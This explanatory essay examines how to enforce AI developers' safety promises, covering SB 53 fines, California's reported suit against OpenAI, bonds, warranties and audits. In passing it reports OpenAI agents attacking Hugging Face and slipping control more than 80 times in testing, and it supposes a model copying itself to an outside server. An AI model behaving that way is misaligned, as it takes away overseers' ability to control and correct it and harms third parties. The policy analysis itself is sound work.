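Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, not over the missing tiers. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena served on September 29. Bonta sued on November 16. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct.

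The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, even though it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

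If Bonta wins on the deception claim, developers could have to pay for breaking safety promises made outside any legally required framework. That would make it riskier to include ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, which could lead companies to keep such promises more carefully or stop making them.

### Why fines reward vague promises

A developer that can be fined only for breaking its own promises can protect itself by promising less. Suppose a company can promise to test every new model either for at least four weeks or "as appropriate". It releases five models a year, has a 10 percent chance of testing each one for less than four weeks, and expects the attorney general to prove half of any breaches. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the company could expect $250,000 a year in fines under the specific promise and almost nothing under the vague one, because the attorney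 general would have to show that less testing was inappropriate.

If delaying a single model by a week costs $50 million, a company will not test for longer to avoid an expected fine of $250,000. But it may have a lawyer weaken the wording of its safety promise, since that costs almost nothing. Gallagher makes the first part of this argument, that the fine is too small to improve safety work, by comparing the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's reported value of $730 billion.

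Specific promises have benefits that work against this incentive. They reassure customers and help a company recruit people who care about safety. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks suggests that they also help departments cooperate. But a company can keep most of those benefits by putting its specific promises in a voluntary policy and its vague ones in the document the law enforces.

The wording of OpenAI's legal framework shows what enforcement would involve.

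| Subject | OpenAI's wording | What a prosecutor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Uses them "where appropriate and practicable" | That using them was both |
| Outside experts | "May solicit" their input | Nothing would be a breach |
| Release | Does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | That the risk exceeded a level that OpenAI itself judges |
| Reports on its most capable models | Decides every six months whether to update them | That it made no decision |
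| Changes to the framework | Publishes material changes within 30 days | That it published late |

The last two promises are easy to enforce but concern paperwork. The promise about release matters most to the public, and a breach of it would be the hardest to prove.

### Frameworks before and after SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and backed monetary penalties for companies that broke their frameworks. In its endorsement, it described its own Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote, "Now all covered models will be legally held to this standard." Shortly before the law took effect, however, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting that policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework covers its approach to reducing risks and largely reflects practices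 it has followed for years.

OpenAI similarly divided its safety practices between two documents. It writes that its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements" and that its Preparedness Framework will cover practices that go further. The Frontier Governance Framework appeared three months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework.

These two cases fit the theory that fines dilute promises, but they do not establish it. Both companies may have wanted a separate document because SB 53 and the EU's code of practice specify what it should contain. OpenAI's version serves both and covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, so legal requirements may have widened the range of risks the company addresses in writing. The law also does not easily explain Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because that promise was in the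 voluntary policy and Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53.

SB 53's main fine does not cover many of the promises that matter most. For example, Anthropic could abandon its promise to pause without changing the document that California enforces. An audit alone would not solve this. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. She proposes that an expert body write minimum standards under government supervision, as one does for company accounts in the United States.

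Even clear promises are hard to enforce if nobody checks them. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. In the OpenAI case, a small nonprofit noticed the missing tiers by reading public documents, but it could not have noticed a careless evaluation that way.

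Google and xAI have also defended releases by arguing that a promise did not cover the model they released. In February 2026 Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult puzzle test, up from 31.1 percent for the model that Google said the mode was based on. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week afterward it released a new model, which suggested to her that users had been using that model all along.

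In 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The first release came before California's SB 53 took effect, so xAI was reinterpreting its promise before the state could fine it for doing so.

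*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends the law more fully. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It argues that companies understand the technology best, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they find, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, flexible frameworks are acceptable for now because governments do not yet know what to require.

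Vague frameworks would undermine that purpose too, since a company that promises only that its testing will be appropriate discloses little about what it does. The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California must make early, and it calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation. Developers may not oppose all such changes. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). A company can write a cautious framework and still favor stricter rules, because those rules would also bind its competitors.

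## How the size, enforcement and prepayment of a penalty change behavior

The largest AI developers could pay a typical American fine for a missed safety commitment with less than an hour's revenue. Larger fines would get more of their attention but would also give them more reason to hide a breach. The size of a fine matters little if nobody collects it. In Italy, where late charges are hard to enforce, contractors finish most public works late. Making firms put up money or a guarantee in advance has a better record. But part of the benefit in construction and oil seems to come from keeping out weaker firms, which would help less in an industry with only a few leading developers.

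### Fines compared with revenue

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would cost the same company $1.5 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Developer with $50 billion a year | Developer with $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes of revenue | 17.5 hours of revenue |
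| New York: $3 million for a repeat violation | 32 minutes of revenue | 2.2 days of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million a day | 0.7% of daily revenue | 73% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order: $10 million a day | 7% of daily revenue | 730% of daily revenue |
| EU: 3% of turnover | 11 days of revenue | At least 11 days of revenue |

A fixed fine is a hundred times heavier for the smaller company, while a percentage fine burdens both about equally. A fixed fine high enough to worry the largest developers could therefore ruin a small one.

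Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how much the breach saves or earns the company, not on whether the company can afford the fine. If finishing an overdue report would take $50,000 of staff time, even the richest developer should finish it once the chance of a $1 million fine exceeds 5 percent. But the same fine is small compared with the income from releasing a model weeks early. Small fines may therefore get documents published without much effect on releases.

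### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can even make the behavior it punishes more common. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence, from a study of late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not mention a penalty.

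For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. The center added this to a monthly bill of about $380. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the centers dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

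The table gives the average number of late arrivals per center each week, calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents were fined for it, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Until then, a parent who was often late might have feared something worse, such as losing the child's place, and removing the fine did not bring back that fear. Another common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers and came to see the extra time as a service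 they were buying, even though the teachers got none of the money.

Either process could affect an AI developer. A company that breaks a safety promise today doesn't know how customers, staff and legislators will react, and a $1 million maximum might reassure it about the government's response. Managers who had treated a safety date as an obligation might also come to see missing it as a budgeted expense. But a developer could still face other consequences, such as a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, so it has little reason to think a fixed fine is the worst that could happen.

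Treating a fine as a price is not always harmful, since paying it may be better than rushing to meet a commitment. It becomes a problem when the fine is far smaller than the harm, as it would be if a company paid $1 million to release a dangerous model.

### Later tests of the day-care result

A French town got the opposite result with a more elaborate fine. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 after-school centers. Late pickups fell from a monthly average of about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40 percent (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*).

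The town had involved parents in designing the fine, and it explained the rule in terms of the burden on staff instead of the cost to the budget. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit the combination of these measures. They compared one year with the next, so they cannot show which measure mattered or how much lateness would have changed without a fine. Lateness was also rare from the start, at about 0.6 percent of pickups, so these parents may have been more willing to cooperate than those in Haifa.

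Survey experiments have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Americans recruited online, asked to imagine themselves as the parents, said they would be late less often under a fine and as often as before once it ended. A similar test on tax reporting gave the same pattern. People may misjudge what they would do in real life, but these results make it unsafe to assume that fines usually backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that fines usually backfire, and they thought a very large fine would probably stop lateness.

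The French scheme is closer to EU law than to California's. A fine based on a percentage of turnover adjusts to the company's size, much as the town's fine adjusted to income. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, so a developer cannot treat the fine as the only consequence of a breach.

### Large fines and the motive to conceal

Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a commitment and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone outside will find out. If it reports the breach, it pays a fine, F. If it hides the breach, it has a 20 percent chance of paying F plus an extra sanction for concealment, S. With q as the chance of discovery, honesty is cheaper only if

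S > F·(1 − q)/q

If a hidden breach has a 20 percent chance of being detected, the added sanction for hiding it must be more than four times the fine for the breach to make hiding it cost more than admitting it. That means more than $4 million for a $1 million fine, and more than $6 billion for a $1.5 billion fine. California's maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million, the same as for breaking the framework. If the state could charge for both, hiding the breach would cost an expected $400,000, compared with $1 million for admitting it. A company might still confess to protect its reputation, but the fines would give it a financial reason to hide the breach.

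Raising the chance of discovery is often more practical than raising the sanction. If the chance is 50 percent, the added penalty for hiding a breach (S) only has to exceed the fine for the breach itself (F) to make hiding more expensive than reporting. A regulator can also reduce the fine for a breach that a company reports itself. If F and S were both $1.5 billion and the chance of discovery were 20 percent, hiding would cost an expected $600 million, so the reduced fine would have to be below that. However, the discount also makes breaking the promise cheaper for a company that always planned to confess.

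A very large fine can also discourage a developer from finding out whether it has broken a commitment. A developer that never checks whether its tests followed the promised method knows of no breach to report, and an investigator would have trouble showing that it lied. Legislators could treat the failure to check as a separate breach, but they would then have to specify how thorough the checking must be.

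### Late charges that are hard to collect

Italian law requires public works contracts to include a penalty for late completion of 0.03 to 0.1 percent of the contract price per day. *Time Overruns as Opportunistic Behavior in Public Procurement* (D'Alpaos, Moretto and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 78 percent of 45,370 projects completed between 2000 and 2006 still finished late, with an average delay of about five months.

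D'Alpaos and colleagues treat delay as a choice a contractor may make because construction costs go up and down. Suppose a contractor will receive €1 million for a job that would cost €900,000 today, leaving a profit of €100,000. In six months the cost is equally likely to be €700,000 or €1.1 million. If the contractor waits and builds only if the cost has fallen, it has a 50 percent chance of earning €300,000. Even if it earns nothing when the cost rises, waiting is worth €150,000 on average, which is more than the profit from building today.

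A late charge of 0.03 percent a day would come to €54,000 over 180 days. If the contractor were certain to pay it, waiting would be worth €96,000, slightly less than building now. If the chance of having to pay were only 50 percent, waiting would be worth €123,000, and the contractor would delay. Whether the charge prevents the delay therefore depends on how likely it is to be collected.

#### Why a buyer might not enforce the charge

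An Italian public buyer can deduct a late charge from what it owes the contractor, but the contractor can then sue to get the money back. Defending the case costs the buyer money and causes political trouble, especially if citizens cannot use the building until the case ends. Suppose the charge is €300 a day, the buyer expects a court to let it keep 80 percent, and a trial would cost it €24,000. The buyer would expect to keep €240 a day, so it gains by going to court only if the delay exceeds 100 days. A contractor who knows this can finish up to 100 days late without paying the charge. If slower courts double the buyer's costs, that period also doubles.

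D'Alpaos and colleagues found that delays were longer where civil trials took longer and where contract prices varied more. They used price variation as a stand-in for uncertain costs, and both results fit their model. But the effect of slow courts appears modest. Across Italian provinces, delays were only 3 to 5 percent longer where trials lasted about 300 days longer. Trials took about 1,015 days in southern Italy and 650 in the rest of the country, yet delays relative to the planned time were similar except on contracts above €5 million. Slow courts probably added to delays that already had many other causes.

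#### Why a higher charge may be worth less than it seems

Courts can reduce a penalty they consider excessive, so a higher charge may be harder to collect. D'Alpaos and colleagues assume in their model that once the charge passes a reasonable level, the chance of enforcement is inversely proportional to the square root of the charge. Raising the charge from a reasonable €300 a day to €1,200 would then cut the chance of enforcement to 50 percent, so the contractor's expected charge would only double, to €600 a day.

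They then calculated how much a contractor would pay for each day of delay. If courts accepted a charge of 0.1 percent of the price per day as reasonable, it would remove the gain from waiting unless costs were very volatile. At 0.03 percent, the contractor would almost always gain by waiting. These figures depend on assumed costs and enforcement rates, but they suggest that a moderate charge that courts will uphold can work better than a severe one that courts may reduce.

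An AI regulator could have the same difficulty as the Italian buyers. It would have to pay staff and lawyers to prove that a well-funded company's safety work fell short, for a fine of perhaps $1 million. Developers would learn which breaches the regulator considers too costly to pursue.

### Caps, extensions and renegotiation

Italian law caps late charges at 10 percent of the contract price. At 0.1 percent a day, a contractor reaches the cap after 100 days, which is much shorter than the average delay. The buyer can then end the contract and hire someone else. A cap protects a firm from ruin over an honest mistake, but the buyer needs another remedy once the firm reaches it, because further delay adds no charge. California's law has no equivalent to replacing the contractor when an AI developer's report is late.

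Extensions make a late charge fairer when the firm did not cause the delay. If a regulator changes the required tests in May, a developer has a good case for moving its June deadline. Granting an extension in advance, for stated reasons, lets evaluators finish without rushing, but a regulator that routinely grants extensions after the deadline is waiving the charge. Minnesota collected damages on only 24 percent of late road projects, so a contractor who expected average treatment might have seen a $10,000 daily charge as closer to $2,400.

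The two sides may also renegotiate after a breach because both would rather finish the project than fight. The F-35 program renegotiated with Lockheed Martin over its on-time fees. With AI developers, a renegotiated deal may produce more safety work than a fine would, as long as companies do not come to expect renegotiation.

Contract law limits what a private customer can do about weak enforcement. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a theoretical paper by the head of a compliance consultancy, points out that a customer needs a larger payment when failures are hard to prove. If poor human oversight of an AI system costs a client $10 million, and the client can prove such a failure half the time, the contract would have to promise $20 million for the client to break even on average. Bauer argues that American courts, which tie agreed damages to loss, would not enforce the higher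 sum, while English courts might if the client had a legitimate interest in keeping human oversight effective. The promise is also worth no more than the provider can pay, a problem that prepayment addresses.

### How a performance bond works

The simplest form of prepayment is a deposit. A developer might give a regulator $20 million and lose the money if it broke a specified commitment. The regulator would not have to collect from an unwilling or bankrupt company, but the two could still argue over whether the developer had broken the commitment. The Italian buyers also held their contractors' money, and the contractors could still take them to court.

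NASBP (2024), the trade association for American bond producers, describes a surety bond as a contract between three parties, in which the surety guarantees one party's work to another. A construction bond usually works like this:

1. The contractor applies to a surety, which examines its finances and record. For larger bonds, Leskanic and Angel report, the surety also looks at its reputation, staff, equipment and working methods.
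2. If the surety approves, the contractor pays it a premium, and the surety guarantees the work up to a maximum sum.
3. If the contractor fails to do the work, the owner declares a default and makes a claim.
4. The surety investigates. If the claim is valid, it can help the contractor finish, bring in another one, or pay the owner up to the maximum.
5. The surety then seeks repayment from the contractor.

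A bond differs from ordinary insurance because the contractor must eventually repay the surety. The surety bears the loss mainly when the contractor cannot repay it.

The U.S. government has required bonds on federal contracts since 1894, according to another NASBP guide (2024). The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires them for construction contracts above $150,000.

### Better firms or better behavior

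Bonding can reduce failures by screening out careless builders or by making builders more careful. Suppose a government hires ten builders. Five are careful and fail on 10 percent of jobs, and five are careless and fail on 30 percent, so the average failure rate is 20 percent. If a surety refused to bond the careless builders, the average would fall to 10 percent, even if no builder changed its behavior. If the surety bonded all ten, but the threat of losing money halved each builder's failure rate, the average would also fall to 10 percent.

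The difference matters for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. A government that can choose among hundreds of road builders can exclude the worst and still get its roads built. A bonding rule that excluded one of five leading AI developers might make the public safer, but to do much more, it would have to improve the behavior of the other four.

#### Federal construction

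Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied American government contracts from 2005 to 2015. They used a change in the contract size above which construction firms needed a bond to compare similar projects with and without one. Bonding reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. After subtracting the cost of bond premiums, they estimate savings of about 4 percent of the federal construction budget and 16 percent on mid-size projects.

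This is stronger evidence than a comparison of bonded and unbonded firms, because better firms get bonds more easily. Giuffrida and Rovigatti think bonding works both by influencing who wins the contract and by improving enforcement during the work, but they call the evidence for both explanations only suggestive. Their earlier paper on federal service contracts, *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (2018), attributes the benefit of private oversight to screening bidders. The main results concern time and cost, so bonded contractors may have saved time by doing worse work.

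Screening can also exclude good firms. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites*, a 2026 law review article, notes a widespread belief that bonding unnecessarily keeps women- and minority-owned businesses out of government construction. A young AI company with a good safety team but little money could be excluded in a similar way.

#### Texas oil and gas

A small oil company, like the developer with only $2 billion in the earlier liability example, may be unable to pay for all the damage it causes, which weakens its incentive to prevent that damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private coverage for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on a company's safety record and ability to pay for cleanup.

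Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers' environmental results improved substantially after the bond requirement, while their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production that may have been doing more harm than good stopped.

The shift toward larger companies is a selection effect. The improvement among small producers could come from careless companies leaving, the remaining ones taking more care, or both. Still, Boomhower measured environmental outcomes rather than punctuality, so this is some of the best evidence that prepayment can reduce harm to people outside the contract.

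A bond loses its effect if it is much smaller than the cost it is meant to cover. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds would not pay the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, Texas required only $25,000 from an operator with up to ten wells, an amount last revised in 1991. If plugging ten wells cost $200,000, a failing company could leave the state with a $175,000 bill. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year. A fixed AI bond could become inadequate much faster, because models and the companies that sell them grow so quickly.

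### Whether a surety could price AI safety work

A surety could probably guarantee that a developer will publish a risk report by June 30, but guaranteeing that the report will be good is much harder. The deadline is clear, anyone can check whether the developer met it, and the developer's past punctuality helps the surety estimate the risk.

Construction sureties prefer to see exactly what a contractor has promised to build. According to National Academies guidance, full-value bonds may be hard to get when one company both designs and builds a project, because the surety has no finished design to study. AI safety work often has the same problem, because developers cannot yet specify in advance what evidence would show that a model is safe.

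The surety would also have little history to work from. If a developer had kept all of its last 20 safety promises, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 kept promises in a row. Anthropic's archive of finished and retired roadmap goals had seven entries by late October 2026. The promises would also have to be alike, and a company's record with last year's models may not predict how it will handle stronger ones.

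On a $100 million bond, a 1 percent chance of forfeiture means an expected loss of $1 million, and a 10 percent chance means $10 million. A surety that couldn't tell which chance applied to a given developer might charge every developer a premium near the higher figure. Careful developers would then pay as much as careless ones, so the premium would not reward better safety work.

A surety has the right to be repaid by the company it bonds, so it loses money mainly when that company can't repay. A builder often defaults because it has run out of money, so its surety has good reason to examine how well it is run. A large AI developer could break a safety promise and still be rich enough to repay the surety in full, in which case a bond would add little assurance of payment. The surety might offer such a company a cheap bond after studying its accounts and hardly look at its safety team.

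A surety could protect itself by demanding cash collateral for the full sum, but the bond would then work like a deposit. Hiring a replacement evaluator would also be difficult because, unlike a builder taking over a bridge, the evaluator would need access to the developer's unreleased model and probably its staff.

Sureties on very large construction projects sometimes guarantee less than the full contract value. NASBP's chief executive, quoted in ENR's *Surety Guarantees*, says sureties still assess the risk as carefully as for a full bond. An AI bond could likewise start small and cover only clear promises. However, clear promises about dates are also the easiest for a hurried team to keep by testing less.

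### AI bonds that pay for harm

Proposals for AI bonds and bounties mostly avoid penalizing late work. Money would change hands after harm or forbidden development, so a developer would have less reason to rush a safety report. The table compares these proposals with a performance bond.

| Proposal | Who defines the trigger | Who judges it | What it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond on a safety deliverable | The law or contract | The surety, after a claim; a court if the parties disagree | A missed promise |
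| AI risk bond | The developer, before selling the bond | Whoever the bond's terms name | Harmful or seriously misleading behavior by a model |
| AI catastrophe bond | The bond's terms | A court, a measurement or a count of industry losses, depending on the design | Mostly harm |
| Fine-insured bounty | A legislature, perhaps loosely | Left open | Forbidden AI development |

#### AI risk bonds

An AI risk bond would be a loan from investors, held in a protected account. If the developer's model misbehaved in a way defined in advance in the bond's terms, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back with interest. Possible triggers include exploiting a loophole in the model's instructions or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safety practices, and investors would accept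 lower interest from safer companies.

If the developer defines the trigger, a regulator does not have to predict every way a model might fail. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest if the trigger is vague or too narrow. They are probably right about vagueness, since it adds uncertainty, but investors should prefer a narrow trigger because they lose money only when it applies. On a $100 million bond, a broad trigger with a 4 percent yearly chance of paying out would cost investors an expected $4 million a year. A narrow one with a 1 percent chance would cost them $1 million, so they could accept less interest. The developer could therefore save money by narrowing its promise, unless auditors or a regulator set a minimum scope for the trigger.

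#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the cost of rare disasters such as hurricanes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. Ordinary insurers cannot easily cover AI disasters because there is no stable record of past losses and one event could exceed an insurer's capital.

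The developer would pay investors a yearly sum for the cover. Part of that sum would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The proposal includes several possible triggers for a payout. Waiting for courts to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not be a reliable sign of disaster. Counting losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would then help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

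AI Frontiers estimates the price of cover by assuming that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. Because the risk is so uncertain, it adds four to six times that amount, for a yearly charge of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could fund $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The 2 percent figure is an assumption, since there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate it from. The incentive would be small at first. On $100 million of cover, a developer whose safety score lowered its rate from 14 percent to 10 percent would save $4 million a year, or about 42 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Investors would pay for damage that the developer might otherwise have to cover itself, so a badly priced bond could make the developer less careful. And if the index measured the number of tests or policies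 instead of their quality, developers could improve their scores without making their models safer.

#### Fine-insured bounties

The website Extinction Bounties proposes enormous fines for developing unsafe AI, paid to the first person who exposes a violation. Developers would have to insure themselves against the fines, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and raise premiums for risky work.

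The bounty would make concealment much harder. Suppose 50 employees know about a violation and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If the bounty raised each person's chance to 10 percent, a report would be almost certain, although in practice colleagues may discourage each other from speaking up. Large fines normally give companies a motive to conceal violations, and a higher chance of discovery would weaken it.

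Insuring the fines would be much more difficult. The proposal would leave the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy", suggesting that existing models are acceptable but that training a more powerful one probably is not. An insurer could hardly price coverage under that rule, especially since, according to the site, a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient. No insurer could pay such a fine, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the insurer would not increase its incentive.

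Even a clearer rule could damage safety work if it offered a reward for evidence of any serious lapse. If an evaluator wrote that a test had been too short, a colleague could submit that record for a very large reward. The reward would expose some lapses, but it would also give managers a strong reason to keep such doubts out of writing, so later evaluators couldn't learn from them.

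## Contract terms that protect quality under a deadline

Buyers of roads, buildings and ships combine late charges with other terms that make bad work expensive. They test the work before accepting it, hold back money until the contractor repairs defects, and sometimes pay more for better materials. The evidence for these terms is mixed, and most of them would need an agreed standard for adequate work, which AI safety work lacks. Even so, cutting corners would be much harder for a developer that had to wait for an outside reviewer's approval than for one that only had to publish a document on time.

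### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test protects quality only if the tester reports honestly and knows what to look for. Since 1995, federal rules have let American states accept roads partly on the contractor's own test results. On Florida projects from 2003 and 2004, contractors reported asphalt densities significantly closer to the target than the state found in separately chosen samples, although the state's results for air voids were more favorable than the contractors'. *Asphalt QC/QA and contractor-performed quality control* (2006) mostly found no significant difference when contractors and highway agencies tested side by side. Side-by-side testing can catch a contractor that measures badly, but it may miss one that samples only its best work. An AI developer could similarly run every test properly and report only the favorable results.

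*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent checks on AI developers at four levels of assurance. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

| Assurance | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's ordinary interface, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
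| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; safety records; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Years | All models, records and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

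In January 2026 they considered limited assurance achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. They expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if someone invested in them. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a safety assessment would probably need at least moderate assurance, where auditors rerun some of the company's tests and can detect cherry-picked results. At the limited level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value.

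Auditors with better access would still need a standard to apply, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for judging frontier AI systems. A road inspector can look up whether a density reading passes, but an AI reviewer has to decide whether a developer searched hard enough for dangerous behavior.

A developer can also change an AI model soon after it passes, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that state which version and safeguards they cover, and that lapse when either changes materially.

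### Retainage and warranties

The Navy withheld payments over dirty pipes, which suggests that retainage can get defects repaired. The KC-46 tanker shows that it cannot speed up a repair when nobody yet knows how to make it. Business customers could hold back part of an AI developer's fee until an outside review confirmed its safety assessment, or a regulator could hold a deposit from the developer for a year after release.

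A warranty gives the buyer more time to find defects. The contractor must repair any that appear within a set period, often five years. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Indiana measures roughness, ruts, cracks and friction at the end of that period before it releases the contractor.

*Performance of warranted asphalt pavements* (Sadeghi, McDaniel and Haddock, 2016) found that Indiana's warranted roads were smoother and less rutted than ordinary ones, and projected that they could last 10 to 14 years longer. The actual difference was smaller in five matched pairs, where the study found that the warranted roads outlasted the others by one to seven years. Roads & Bridges' *Running back guarantee?* notes that a poor choice of comparison road, such as one with an unexpected rise in traffic, could have made the warranties look more effective than they were. The researchers therefore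 also compared ten warranted roads with 116 ordinary ones. This reduces the effect of any one poor match, but the state may still have chosen promising projects for warranties.

Wisconsin and Colorado got opposite results. The Wisconsin figures, from *Pavement Warranty Program in Wisconsin* (Battaglia, 2009), cover asphalt laid over loose material or old asphalt. The Colorado figures come from *Cost-Benefit Evaluation of Short-Term Warranties for Hot Mix Asphalt Pavements* (Goldbaum, 2012), which compared ten pairs of projects.

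| State and measure | Warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, damage score after 12 years (higher is worse) | 18 | 43 |
| Wisconsin, roughness after 12 years | 1.22 m/km | 1.70 m/km |
| Colorado, roughness after about 10 years | 1.26 m/km | 1.11 m/km |
| Colorado, rut depth after about 10 years | 0.22 inches | 0.17 inches |
| Colorado, average number of cracks across the road | 13.8 | 9.9 |

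Warranted asphalt in Wisconsin also cost about 17 percent less per ton in recent seasons. Battaglia found no clear benefit from warranties on asphalt laid over old concrete or on new concrete roads, but had little data on warranted roads of either kind. In Colorado, the warranted roads cost $12,635 more per lane-mile to build and monitor. They cost less to maintain, but Goldbaum concluded that the warranties were not worth the money.

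The Colorado contractors offered a likely explanation when they said they would do very little differently under a warranty. If they built warranted roads the same way as others, the warranty could not have improved quality. Eight of the ten warranties lasted only three years, so the contractors may have expected most defects to appear after the warranty ended.

Ohio's experience suggests that warranties are also hard to enforce. A 1999 law required them on at least a fifth of the state's major projects, but by 2005 legislators had made a fifth the maximum instead, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Construction Equipment Guide's *Officials Unsure of Impact of Highway Warranties* reports that the state cut back partly because a well-laid surface can fail when the base beneath it is unstable. The Ohio Department of Transportation (2007) said that some districts, but not others,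 had trouble getting contractors to make repairs.

A defect period for AI safety work would raise the same question of blame. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot copy itself to an outside server, and six months later the model does so. The developer may have tested carelessly, or someone may have since invented a tool that made the escape possible. A second auditor would have to use the original test records to decide what a competent team could have found at the time.

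Later checks could still deter careless work. In the earlier example, a careless check saved the developer $2 million. Its expected cost was $1 million, half from a 5 percent chance of a $10 million sanction and half from possible accidents and lawsuits. If a second audit raised the chance of discovery to 30 percent, the expected sanction would rise to $3 million and the total expected cost to $3.5 million, more than the $2 million saved. However, unlike a contractor who can repave a bad road, a developer cannot undo harm its model has caused or recall weights it has published.

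### Pay tied to measured quality

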